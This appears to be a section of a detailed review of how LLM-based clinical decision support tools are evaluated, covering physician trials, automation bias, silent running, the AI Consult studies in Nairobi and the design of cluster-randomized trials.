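Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025), much the same team that ran the 2024 trial on diagnosis, reported the 2025 trial in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*. A later trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, took place in Pakistan. The table compares these trials with the studies of Prof. Valmed and of the tool for skin disease. The scores are not comparable between rows because the cases and grading differed.

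| Study | Participants | Without tool | With tool | Tool alone | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (2024), diagnosis | 50 physicians, up to six cases each | 74% | 76% | 16 points above physicians without it | 519 s with the tool, 565 s without (not significant) |
| Goh and colleagues (2025), treatment and testing | 92 physicians, up to five cases each | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 802 s with the tool, 690 s without |
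| *LLM-trained physicians*, diagnosis | 58 physicians, up to six cases each | 42.6% | 71.4% | 11.5 points above physicians with it | 604 s with the tool, 635 s without (not significant) |
| Prof. Valmed, diagnosis (MedPage Today) | 82 physicians, three cases each | 35.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 94 s with the tool, 206 s without |
| Chanda and colleagues, skin disease | 46 physicians, 16 questions each | 70.8% | 82.6% | About 87.5% | Not compared |

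The earliest of these trials, run in November and December 2023, tested diagnosis. Physicians had an hour for up to six cases, with or without GPT-4, and both arms could use their ordinary reference sources. Graders scored the list of possible diagnoses, the arguments for and against each, and the proposed next steps. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, compared with the control arm, physicians with GPT-4 scored only two points higher, which was not a significant difference, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher. Physicians may have gained so little because they rejected good suggestions or left important details out of their questions, but the scores alone can't show which.

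The 2025 trial covered decisions about treatment and further tests, such as what to do about a lump found by chance in a patient's lung. Such questions can have several reasonable answers, so a panel of five experts listed acceptable points for each case. The physicians received each case in stages and could not change earlier answers when new information arrived. Two graders scored each answer independently without knowing which arm it came from, and their agreement was good (kappa 0.80).

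After the researchers adjusted for differences between physicians and between cases, the physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than the control arm (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). They scored almost the same as GPT-4 alone on this task. They also spent about two minutes longer on each case, but this does not seem to explain much of the gain, because the difference was still 5.4 points after adjustment for time.

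The length of the answers matters more, because graders gave points for each acceptable item but did not subtract any for wrong ones, so a physician could gain by writing more. Adjusting for length reduced the difference to 3.7 points, though this may overcorrect, since a better plan can also take more words to describe. In a separate rating, a single blinded reviewer saw potential for severe harm in 7.7% of responses with GPT-4 and 7.5% without it. The trial is therefore good evidence that the physicians thought of more appropriate actions, but not that they made fewer dangerous errors.

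**Physicians trained to use an LLM.** The trial in Pakistan found a far larger gain, of 27.5 points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Physicians in both arms had been trained to use LLMs, so the trial measured the effect of access to an LLM among trained physicians, not the effect of the training. The researchers concluded that the result underscored the need for such training, but testing its effect would require randomizing some physicians to go without it.

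Training may still partly explain why the gain was so much larger than in 2023. The control arm's low score may also have contributed, because it left more room for improvement. Even with training, physicians who used the LLM scored 11.5 points lower than the LLM alone.

In the trial of Prof. Valmed, physicians were no more accurate with the tool but took less than half as long per case. The three cases came from published reports and involved rare diseases such as Cogan syndrome, an inflammation of the eyes and inner ears. Only about a quarter of the physicians were rheumatologists. The tool alone was right in a third of cases, so physicians could not have gained much accuracy by following it more closely.

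The trial was too small to rule out a modest effect. Even if all the answers counted as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy would run from about 14 points worse with the tool to 10 points better. Physicians in the tool arm more often had a right answer among their three suggestions (49.2% against 39.2%), but this difference was not significant either.

The time saved is an advantage only if the care is as good. Whether an LLM saves time also seems to depend on the task and the users, since the medical students in the trial by Roemer and colleagues took 505 seconds per case with an LLM and 287 without one.

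### What happens when the advice is wrong

Chanda and colleagues recorded enough detail to calculate both measures of reliance. Their tool, CORA, searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, then answers and cites passages. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they gave an answer, saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported CORA's answer, and decided whether to change their own.

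In the 736 decisions, the physicians changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones. They adopted CORA's answer in 110 of the 171 decisions (64.3%) where they were initially wrong and CORA was right, and kept their own in 31 of the 48 (64.6%) where they were initially right and CORA was wrong.

Physicians therefore missed 61 correct answers through under-reliance and lost 17 through over-reliance. The other six answers they changed from right to wrong were ones where CORA had given the same answer as they first had. If they had followed CORA every time, their accuracy would have been about 87.5%, and if they had followed it only when it was right, 94%. Missed corrections were more common than harmful changes, though not necessarily more dangerous.

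Citations made a large difference. When CORA was wrong but the physician thought at least one source supported its answer, the physician gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 decisions, compared with two of 25 when no source seemed supportive. In the antibiotic example, a guideline passage that recommends nitrofurantoin for bladder infections would look like good support for the tool's answer, but it might not mention kidney function.

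The citations may not have caused the physicians to change their minds. Physicians rated the sources after seeing CORA's answer, and those who already found the answer convincing may have been more willing to call a source supportive. The numbers are also small. Chanda and colleagues suggest an experiment that pairs right and wrong answers with sources that support them, contradict them or only cover the same topic.

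The overall gain of 11.8 points probably exaggerates what CORA would add in practice. The physicians were not supposed to look anything up, so an ordinary textbook might have helped them too. The researchers also used only the questions for which CORA had found enough material, less than half of the original set. Having to judge every source may have made the physicians more careful than usual, so over-reliance could be worse in a clinic.

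Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to work through six cases, with the option of consulting recommendations from GPT-4o. The physicians had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate an AI's output. One group received the model's unmodified recommendations, and the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

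The group given advice with planted errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the planted errors lowered scores on the other three by an average of about 28 points. The course did not make the physicians immune to bad advice, though it may have made them less vulnerable to it.

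Qazi and colleagues attribute the difference to automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. That is probably only part of the explanation, because the control arm had correct advice instead of no advice. For example, a physician might get 60% of cases right alone and 90% with correct advice. Even if that physician ignored every planted error, and so showed no automation bias, accuracy on those cases would be 30 points lower than with correct advice. A third group with no advice would have shown how much of the loss came from being misled.

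A 2023 study led by Sarah Jabbour did compare wrong advice with none, although it did not use an LLM. Bihorac reports that 457 US clinicians assessed patients with acute respiratory failure and were 11.3 percentage points less accurate when shown systematically biased AI predictions than when unaided. This is better evidence that wrong advice can make clinicians less accurate than they would be with no advice.

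Advice can also make clinicians too confident. In the tool arm of the Prof. Valmed trial, accuracy rose from 22% to 33% and average confidence from 39% to 57%, so the gap between them grew from 17 to 24 percentage points. The control arm was also overconfident. Knitza and colleagues found substantial over-reliance and little under-reliance in the tool arm, whereas the dermatology physicians often rejected good advice. A hospital therefore can't assume that clinicians will respond to its tool the way they responded to another.

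### Advice labeled as AI or human

*Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), an October news report, describes a randomized study that tested whether physicians follow advice less readily because it comes from a machine. The internal medicine faculty in the study rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as advice from human specialists, and they adopted its recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they believed it came from AI or a human specialist.

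If this result holds more widely, labeling advice as AI-generated will do little to make clinicians more careful, and distrust of AI is not a good explanation for under-reliance. Physicians who adopt advice from both sources equally often may still rely on it poorly. For example, they could accept 60% of the recommendations under either label but accept wrong ones as often as right ones.

*Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* seems to point the other way. Mental health clinicians rated psychological advice from a Swedish newspaper column and from GPT-4 without knowing which was which, and they gave higher ratings to answers they believed an expert had written. However, they may have guessed "expert" because they liked the answer. The October study is better evidence about the effect of a label because it avoided this problem by assigning the labels at random.

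### Pooled results

A meta-analysis combines the results of several studies into one estimate. Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy*, pooled 15 studies with 498 physicians and 7,274 case evaluations. Because the studies used different scales, the researchers expressed each result as Hedges' g, which is roughly:

g = (average score with the LLM − average score without it) / standard deviation of the scores

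The pooled value was 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.29), a small effect. If scores follow a bell curve, the average physician with an LLM would do better than about 58% of physicians without one, compared with 50% if the LLM made no difference. By a common conversion, a physician who diagnoses 70% of cases correctly without an LLM would reach about 77% with one (74% to 80% across the confidence interval).

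The benefit varied substantially between studies, so the pooled value of 0.20 is a poor prediction for any particular tool. The 6.5-point gain in the 2025 trial of GPT-4 is about 0.4 standard deviations, twice the pooled value, while the Prof. Valmed trial found no gain.

*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review in *npj Digital Medicine*, was more selective and included ten peer-reviewed studies. Only two studies could be pooled for each main result. On scores that combined diagnosis and treatment, people with an LLM did 4.88 points better than people without one (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 9.12). They were also 1.59 times as likely to make the right diagnosis, but the confidence interval of 0.08 to 32.74 is too wide to show whether the LLM helped or hurt accuracy.

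Wang and colleagues also calculated a prediction interval for the combined scores, a range for the true effect in a new setting, which ran from 31.65 points worse to 41.42 points better. The interval is wide mainly because two studies are too few to estimate how much the effect varies from place to place, and it does not mean that a loss of 30 points is likely. The average result is therefore no substitute for a hospital testing its own tool with its own clinicians.

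The review found no overall difference in time per task (the estimate was 0.4 minutes longer). In studies of documentation, LLM help improved note quality, but about 26% to 36% of the notes contained factual errors.

Both reviews cover studies published by June 2025, so they provide little evidence about the newest models. A more accurate model can correct more of clinicians' mistakes, but only if they accept the corrections. It also makes fewer errors, and clinicians who rarely see errors may stop checking for them.

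### What prepared cases leave out

The writer of a prepared case has already decided which facts matter. A case that gives the patient's kidney function reminds the clinician to consider it. Cases played by actors are somewhat more lifelike, but a clinician watching a video still can't get an answer to a question that nobody planned for. In an early before-and-after study, Goh and others showed 50 physicians a video of a patient with chest pain, with either a White man or a Black woman playing the patient so that the researchers could also look for racial bias.

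The mix of cases is also artificial. Researchers prefer difficult cases because easy ones don't separate good answers from bad, but most patients have common problems that clinicians handle well. A tool that helps with one case in five in a study might help with one patient in 50 in a clinic, while its unnecessary suggestions would affect all 50.

Participants in a study usually have a quiet hour and know that someone will grade their answers. In a clinic, a clinician with patients waiting may skip the tool or read only the first line of its answer. A single session is also too short to show whether, over several months, clinicians will come to trust the tool too much or will tire of its advice and ignore it, as they do with many alerts in live care.

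Studies using prepared cases can measure the quality of a clinician's decision but not its result, because nobody carries out the plan. The patient can't refuse the drug, fail to collect it or come back with a fever.

Researchers can make the cases more realistic with little extra work, for instance by setting a time limit that matches an ordinary visit. For the antibiotic tool, they could leave the kidney test result out of half the cases and count how many nurse practitioners ask for it before they prescribe.

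## Silent running and first supervised use

Silent running tests whether a tool can handle live records before anyone relies on it. Unlike a prepared case, a live record contains only what staff have entered so far. After silent running, a few clinicians can start using the tool with real patients under close supervision.

### Running the tool without showing its output

The hospital would first lock the antibiotic tool's version. It would then connect the tool to the live record system to receive each patient's data when a nurse practitioner would ask for advice. The software would store the advice, the time and a copy of the data where nobody treating the patient can see them. The copy lets reviewers judge the advice using only the data available to the tool at the time, excluding, for example, a kidney result that arrived the next day.

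*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a silent run at Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London. The software, which was not an LLM tool, predicted how long each child would stay at each of 1,052 admissions from January to June 2024. The researchers later compared the hidden predictions with the actual lengths of stay, month by month.

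Advice is harder to check than a predicted length of stay. Researchers can compare the tool's antibiotic with the one the nurse practitioner prescribed, but if they differ, either could be wrong. Pharmacists could settle this by choosing a drug before they see the other two choices. Researchers can also look at what happened to the patient, but her outcome reflects the care she received. If the tool warned of bleeding but the nurse practitioner had already avoided the dangerous drug, the patient would not bleed and the warning would look like a false alarm.

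*AI as an intervention* suggests measuring a proximal outcome, one that comes early and correlates with the outcome of interest. For the antibiotic tool, this could be whether the bacteria in the patient's urine are resistant to the recommended drug. The laboratory can test that even if the patient took a different one.

Few silent studies make such checks. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent evaluations published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported technical measures of accuracy, but far fewer compared the output with the actual clinical condition of patients on site. The review found no formal guidelines for silent studies. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, list "shadow trial" and "shadow evaluation" among the alternative names.

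### Missing data, delays and unusual patients

A tool can do well on stored records and fail on live ones. *The silent trial* reports on a model, again not an LLM, that predicted which infants with a swollen kidney had a blockage. Given one infant with a blockage and one without, the model ranked the infant with the blockage as higher risk 90% of the time on stored data. On live patients it did so 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

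The live patients differed in age and in which kidney was affected, and the format of the images had changed. After the researchers corrected for these differences, the figure was between 85% and 91% in two further silent datasets.

Such a fault may be harder to notice in an LLM tool, because the tool can write a fluent answer from incomplete data. Researchers therefore have to count how often important data are missing. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* also recommends measuring delays, performance in different patient groups, and how often the model is used for patients it does not support. For the antibiotic tool, unsupported patients might include pregnant women or men with urinary catheters.

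Data can also arrive too late to be useful. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) is a study of AI Consult, an LLM tool in the electronic records of Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians there wrote their notes after the visit, so a patient might have gone to collect medicines before the tool could give feedback.

The tool also slowed sharply as more clinicians used it at once, a problem that testing before launch had missed. Engineers reworked the software until it answered in under three seconds on average. A silent run in one small clinic could miss this problem too, so the run should eventually cover as many visits as the hospital expects after deployment.

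### When to reveal a hidden warning

During silent running, the tool may detect a danger that the clinician has missed. Penda ran AI Consult silently for clinicians in its comparison group. One of their patients, a young adult with chest pain and a rapid heartbeat, died. The tool had produced several red alerts, its most serious kind, recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the clinician could not see them. Korom and colleagues concluded that the alerts might have prevented the lapse in care if the clinician had seen and followed them. They concluded the same about two other patients, one with a missed anemia work-up and one newborn with an unsafe prescription.

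About 40% of visits in the comparison group finished with at least one red alert unresolved, so revealing every red alert would have ended the silent run. The research team therefore needs to agree in advance on a narrower rule that states which findings it will disclose, who will check them and how quickly.

For the antibiotic tool, the rule could cover any prescription for a drug to which the patient has a recorded severe allergy. The software would alert a pharmacist outside the care team, who would check the record immediately and phone the prescriber if the warning was correct. A weekly review would provide the same data for the study but would often come too late to help the patient. The pharmacist's check protects patients from false alarms by an unproven tool. Researchers should analyze the cases that triggered an alert separately, since the alert may have changed the patient's care.

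### Deciding whether to move on

The hospital should also set its requirements before the silent run begins, so that it is not tempted to lower them after a disappointing result. The figures below are illustrative.

| What to check | Requirement for the antibiotic tool |
|---|---|
| Missing data | In 98% of visits, the tool finds a recent kidney test or states that there is none |
| Delay | The answer is ready within ten seconds in 95% of visits |
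| Unsupported patients | The tool declines to recommend a drug for any patient outside its intended use |
| Dangerous advice | Two pharmacists find no dangerous drug or dose in 300 consecutive visits |
| Patient groups | Advice is not clearly worse for any age group or for patients with kidney disease |

*A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* adds that before a system advances, developers should document how it handles abnormal inputs. Developers of an LLM tool could give it notes with misspelled drug names or two contradictory weights for the same patient.

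A tool that meets every requirement may still not change care, because silent running does not test how clinicians will respond. When Penda introduced AI Consult, 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. After Penda improved the software and coached its clinicians, the share fell to 20% among those who could see the alerts. It stayed at about 40% among those who could not, which is the only one of these two later figures that a silent run would have produced.

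### First use under supervision

At first, the hospital might let four nurse practitioners use the antibiotic tool, and only when a pharmacist can check each prescription before the patient leaves. An observer would watch some of the visits. The software would log the data it received, the advice it gave, whether the user opened that advice, and what the user then prescribed.

Logs need this much detail because ignored advice can have several causes. Penda's managers realized that an unresolved red alert could mean the clinician had not seen it, had not read it or had disagreed with it. A better screen would help if the clinician had not seen the alert, and shorter text might help if they had not read it. If they had disagreed, the advice itself might be wrong.

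A second patient, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, died early in the rollout after a visit to a clinician who had access to AI Consult. The tool had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. At that time the screen did not display red alerts reliably, and the software did not yet log whether clinicians had acknowledged them, so it is unclear whether the clinician saw the warnings.

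Penda revised AI Consult repeatedly before launch and during the first month of use. The first design showed only red pop-ups for serious problems. Penda added yellow alerts, which clinicians could choose to open, and a green checkmark, because clinicians had been waiting in case an alert was still coming. In one early version, dismissing a red alert triggered another check of unfinished notes, which could produce another red alert. Penda also made the tool less strict about missing details in the patient's history, but kept red alerts for missing vital signs such as temperature and pulse.

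Each revision creates a new version, so a team should make changes only between rounds and report each round separately. Penda treated February 2025 as an induction period and based its main results on the seven weeks that followed.

Before supervised use begins, a team should decide what would make it pause or stop. It should pause immediately after any serious injury that the tool's advice might have caused. The team can calculate how well a stopping rule would work for dangerous prescriptions that the pharmacist catches in time.

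Suppose the hospital would accept one such prescription per 1,000 uses but not one per 100. If it stops at the first one within 300 uses, it has a 95% chance of stopping a tool with the unacceptable rate, but a 26% chance of stopping one with the acceptable rate. If it stops at the second, these chances fall to 80% and 4%. The first rule is safer for patients, and a false alarm mainly causes a delay while the team investigates.

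DECIDE-AI, published in 2022, is a reporting guideline for early studies of AI decision support in live care. It does not set a standard that the tool has to reach. Under the guideline, researchers should describe the tool's version and inputs, how users saw its output, who the users were and how they were trained. They should report how often users' decisions agreed with the tool's advice, what errors and harms occurred, and any changes to the tool during the study. The guideline also covers human factors, such as how easy the tool was to use and whether users got better at it with practice.

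These details help a team design a later trial. For instance, if users needed 20 visits to get used to the tool, a trial that counted those visits would underestimate its effect.

### What 300 uses without serious harm can show

Suppose clinicians use the antibiotic tool 300 times and no patient comes to serious harm. If the true rate of harm is p, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent uses is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

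(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

The rule of three, the shortcut mentioned earlier, puts the upper 95% limit at about three divided by the number of uses. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. The limit is 3% after 100 uses and 0.1% after 3,000. If the hospital later treated 20,000 patients a year with the tool, a rate of 1% would mean 200 serious harms a year.

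The rule assumes that the uses are independent and that someone would have noticed any harm. If four nurse practitioners account for all 300 uses, a design effect of 2 would raise the limit to 2%. A bleed that sends the patient to another hospital might never enter the study's records.

### SHAKED in an emergency department

SHAKED is a decision support tool built on several LLMs and used at Rambam Health Care Campus, a hospital in Haifa, Israel. It analyzes emergency patients' data in real time, suggests diagnoses and treatments, and identifies unusual cases. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes an early-stage evaluation published in *Nature Medicine*. The evaluation followed 1,138 patients for four weeks in two parallel emergency units, only one of which had the tool.

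Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no adverse events. But patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. Consultation cycle times were 9.4 minutes shorter with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.077). The P value implies a 95% confidence interval from about 20 minutes shorter to one minute longer, so a useful time saving remains possible.

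The safety result is weaker than the number of patients suggests, because many were in the unit without the tool. If half were in the unit with the tool, and physicians opened it for half of those patients, it was used about 285 times. By the rule of three, the true rate of adverse events in those uses could still be as high as about 1%.

Physicians' use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% over the study. Each additional hour on shift reduced the odds that a physician would open it by 28%. A physician who opened it for half of patients at the start of a shift would therefore open it for about 21% four hours later. Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue, but fatigue within a shift does not by itself explain a fall over four weeks, since physicians start each shift rested. They may have lost interest once the tool was no longer new, or found that it rarely told them anything useful. The odds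 that they would use it were about three times as high for radiology consultations.

The study's apparent registry entry (Syfrah, 2025) lists length of stay as the main endpoint and describes the study as observational, so differences between the units' patients or staff could also have affected the results.

The tool's developers have reported much better results. In July they said it had cut the time needed to admit patients by an hour and the wait for specialist consultations by 25 minutes, according to Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026). Only some emergency department patients are admitted, so the claim does not directly contradict the study. The study is still the better evidence because it had a comparison group over the same period.

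### A review of 1,469 visits in Kenya

The first version of AI Consult ran only when a clinician clicked a button. Its use rose at nearly all of Penda's 16 clinics between July and September 2024, so a decline like the one in Haifa is not inevitable. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined a random sample of visits from those months in which clinicians requested the most detailed kind of advice. Physicians compared the notes written before the advice, the advice and the final notes.

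| Finding | Visits | Share of 1,469 |
|---|---|---|
| The advice contained hallucinations (invented or inaccurate content) | 50 | 3.4% |
| The advice was potentially harmful | 115 | 7.8% |
| Harmful advice appeared in the final notes | 67 | 4.6% |
| A risk in the original notes was removed or reduced | 118 | 8.0% |
| The advice led to no change in the notes | 917 | 62.4% |

Some hallucinations occurred because the tool lacked local context. The clinician had written "FGC" for "fair general condition", but the tool interpreted it as "female genital circumcision". The tool also flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 meters.

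Most of the harmful advice involved unsuitable medicines or a failure to mention an important possible diagnosis. The reviewers had major concerns about 37 of the 115 cases and minor ones about the rest. Follow-up found no patients injured as a result. The tool removed an existing risk fully in 67 cases and partly in 51, although the paper's abstract describes all 118 as fully mitigated.

The original notes raised safety concerns in 547 visits, while the tool gave harmful advice in 115. The tool could therefore have prevented much more harm if clinicians had followed its helpful guidance in the 362 visits mentioned earlier.

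The paper concludes that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice (58%) than on beneficial advice (22%). The 22% seems to be 118 divided by all 547 visits with a safety concern. Dividing by the 480 visits in which the tool helped or offered useful guidance gives about 25%, still far below 58%.

But the 58% may be too high. When the researchers re-examined the cases of major concern, many involved omissions, such as the tool endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already chosen. A clinician who then left the notes unchanged would appear to have adopted harmful advice. In such a case the tool failed to catch a dangerous plan, but its advice did not lead the clinician to abandon a safe one.

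An earlier audit by Penda's own quality team had found no unsafe advice among 99 rated outputs. By the rule of three, the true rate could have been as high as 3%. If 7.8% of outputs had been unsafe by the team's standard, the chance of finding none in 99 would have been about one in 3,000, so the two groups of reviewers probably had different standards or reviewed different kinds of advice. At the 2.5% rate for major concerns alone, that chance would have been about 8%, so the audit could have missed those by luck.

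The review has no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the tool improved care. Clinicians may also have requested advice mainly for difficult cases.

### Comparing clinicians with and without AI Consult

Korom and colleagues evaluated the second version of AI Consult, which ran automatically in the background and showed the colored alerts. Penda randomly assigned half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics to see the alerts. The study included 57 clinicians with access and 49 without, who together saw patients in 39,579 visits. (The paper's headline figure of 39,849 does not match the sum of its two groups.)

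A panel of 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits from the notes, without knowing which clinicians had the tool. During the main seven weeks, clinicians with access made 16.0% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 6.9% to 24.2%) and 12.7% fewer treatment errors (6.8% to 18.3%) than those without it. These reductions are relative. The share of visits with a treatment error was about seven percentage points lower with the tool, at roughly 49% compared with 57%. The results were similar after the researchers adjusted for the clinic, the patients and the similarity between visits to the same clinician.

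Clinicians with the tool spent a median of 16.4 minutes per visit, compared with 13.0 for those without it. The software alone was not enough to produce the improvement. During the induction period, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4.3% and not statistically significant.

Although chance decided which clinicians had access, the study falls short of a full randomized test of the tool in several ways:

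- **Coaching came with the tool.** Penda gave clinicians with access personal coaching, recognition for good use, and regular reports on how they ranked among their peers. The comparison group did not get this support, so the study measured the effect of the tool and the support together.
- **The groups were not fully separate.** Clinicians with and without access worked in the same clinics, and one reported that better notes had spread to colleagues without the tool. This would make the measured effect too small.
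- **The groups differed somewhat.** Some clinicians left after the random assignment but before the rollout. One region supplied 42.8% of visits in the group with the tool and 34.2% in the other.
- **The raters saw only the notes.** The tool encouraged clinicians to write more, and by the end their notes were typically about 600 characters long, compared with 490 in the other group. Fuller notes can make the same care look better, especially for history-taking, where errors fell most. The raters also agreed only modestly on what counted as an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29).
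- **The model's supplier was involved.** OpenAI, whose GPT-4o ran the tool, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

The evidence on patients' health was much weaker. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call, fewer than 8,000 in each group, and detecting a difference that small would take about 24,000 per group. A later randomized trial in Penda's clinics, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, made a patient outcome its main endpoint.

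## Designing a randomized trial in live care: the Kenyan example

Ambrose Agweyu and colleagues published *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, their cluster-randomized trial of AI Consult, in June 2026. Between April 22 and July 16, 2025, they enrolled patients of 103 clinical officers at Penda Health's 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and see patients on their own, much as nurse practitioners do in the US. Treatment failed within 14 days for about 2% of patients in each arm, with no statistically significant difference between the arms, but officers with the tool wrote better notes and treatment plans.

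### Whom to randomize

Drug trials usually randomize individual patients. If a trial of decision support did the same, each clinician would have the tool for some patients and not for others. A clinician who learns from an alert to count a feverish child's breaths will probably count the next child's too, even with the software switched off. This contamination of the control arm makes the tool look less useful than it is.

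Agweyu and colleagues randomized officers rather than whole clinics. Randomizing clinics would have reduced contamination, but Penda had only 16, and with eight per arm, one arm could easily have ended up with sicker patients or more experienced staff by chance. The researchers assigned 52 officers to the tool and 51 to the control arm, and each officer stayed in the same arm throughout. A statistician made the assignments in blocks of four, six or eight, which kept the arms about equal in size while making the next assignment hard to guess.

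Officers in both arms shared clinics and could talk about their cases. To limit contamination, the record system showed AI Consult only to officers who logged in with an account from the intervention arm. A configuration error briefly gave some control officers access, which affected 45 visits. Some control officers may also have learned from the tool before the trial, because an earlier version was in use at nearly all the clinics in 2024.

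The researchers recruited patients after randomizing the officers, which carries another risk. Hemming and Taljaard (2020), in *Reflection on modern methods*, warn that recruiters who know a cluster's assignment may enroll different kinds of patients in each arm. They recommend broad eligibility criteria and recruiters who don't know the assignments. The Kenyan trial accepted adults and children with almost any acute complaint, and only 322 of 10,913 eligible patients declined. Patients in the two arms were similar in age, sex and diagnosis, so serious recruitment bias seems unlikely.

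### Stepped rollout and crossover

In a stepped-wedge trial, or stepped rollout, every cluster starts without the tool and gets it at a randomly assigned time. Penda could have switched on AI Consult at two clinics every fortnight until all 16 had it. This design suits an organization that can't launch everywhere at once, or whose clinics would refuse to join a trial in which they might never get the tool.

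The weakness of a stepped-wedge trial is that most visits without the tool happen earlier than most visits with it. If a wave of flu ended halfway through the rollout, patients would recover better in the later weeks, and researchers might attribute the improvement to the tool. They can adjust for such trends, but the adjustment depends on assumptions, often including that the trend is the same at every clinic. Hemming and Taljaard therefore generally prefer a parallel trial, in which both arms run at the same time. Clinics in the control arm can still get the tool at the end if it works. *Cluster‐Randomized Trials in Emergency Care Research* suggests that stepped-wedge trials might be better described as before-and-after studies with a randomized rollout order.

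In a cluster crossover trial, half of the officers would start with the tool and half without it, and they would swap at a set date. Like stepped rollout, this design usually needs fewer patients than a parallel trial because it compares each cluster with itself, as *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine* explains. But officers who start with the tool would carry what they learn from it into their period without it, as in crossover studies with prepared cases, so the design works better for interventions that leave no lasting effect.

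### The control arm and blinding

Officers in both arms used the same electronic record system and could consult their usual reference sources, which might have included a general chatbot on their own phones. If so, the trial measured what AI Consult added to the LLM help officers already had. Officers in the tool arm also had AI Consult 2.0 with its colored alerts. They could ignore the tool, and the researchers added no incentives to use it, so the trial tested the software without the extra coaching and recognition that accompanied it in the study by Korom and colleagues.

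The researchers described the tool in enough detail to identify the version fairly well. It ran on GPT-4o with a low randomness setting and a fixed prompt, which they published. They give the model as the May 2025 release, but enrollment began in April, so either the officers who saw the first patients used an earlier release or the date is wrong.

The officers knew which arm they were in. Patients knew that the study involved AI but not whether their own officer was using it. The research assistants who phoned patients afterwards didn't know either, which matters because a caller who expects the tool to work might press control patients harder about lingering symptoms.

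### Measuring treatment failure

Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days of the visit, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription, a life-threatening event or death. PATH's *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making*, a summary that the trial's sponsor published in March 2025, describes much the same aims, so the researchers did not choose this endpoint after seeing the results.

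Research assistants called each patient on days 3 and 14, and tried again daily if nobody answered. Six Kenyan family physicians then judged the reported events from summaries that did not reveal the officer's trial arm. Two of them assessed each event independently, and a third decided if they could not agree. Adjudication makes the standard more consistent, but the panel could judge only reported events. If an officer overlooked high blood pressure and the patient felt well for two weeks, the visit would probably not count as a failure.

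Follow-up was far more complete than in Korom and colleagues' study, where most patients did not answer the call. Only 90 of the 9,702 patients were lost to follow-up, 61 in the tool arm and 29 in the control arm. This imbalance matters a little because the whole trial recorded only 196 treatment failures. If treatment had failed for one in five of the lost patients, the tool arm would have had about 12 more failures and the control arm about six more.

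### Safety monitoring

An independent data and safety monitoring board could recommend changing, pausing or ending the trial. It reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients, and the researchers had to report serious events to it within 48 hours. The researchers set no formal rule for stopping early if the tool proved effective. Kenya's medical device regulator had decided that the product fell outside its remit.

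After the board's first meeting, PATH hired two academics to work out how much larger the trial would need to be to test whether the tool reduced serious adverse events (hospital admissions and deaths). They estimated that detecting a modest reduction would take more than 100,000 patients, and the trial's organizers decided not to extend it.

### Working out the sample size

Agweyu and colleagues assumed that treatment would fail for 2% of control patients, and they wanted an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 1%. The sample size formula from the discussion of endpoints gives about 2,310 patients per arm, and a slightly more exact version gives 2,320. Both formulas require patients' outcomes to be independent.

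Because patients of the same officer tend to have similar results, the researchers used a design effect of 1.5. They also allowed for losing 10% of patients:

total patients = 2 × 2,320 × 1.5 / 0.9 ≈ 7,700

They set a target of 9,000, or about 90 patients for each of 100 officers. The margin was useful because officers don't all see the same number of patients, and unequal clusters increase the design effect. Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2011), in *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials*, give a formula that allows for this:

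design effect = 1 + [(1 + cv²) × average cluster size − 1] × correlation

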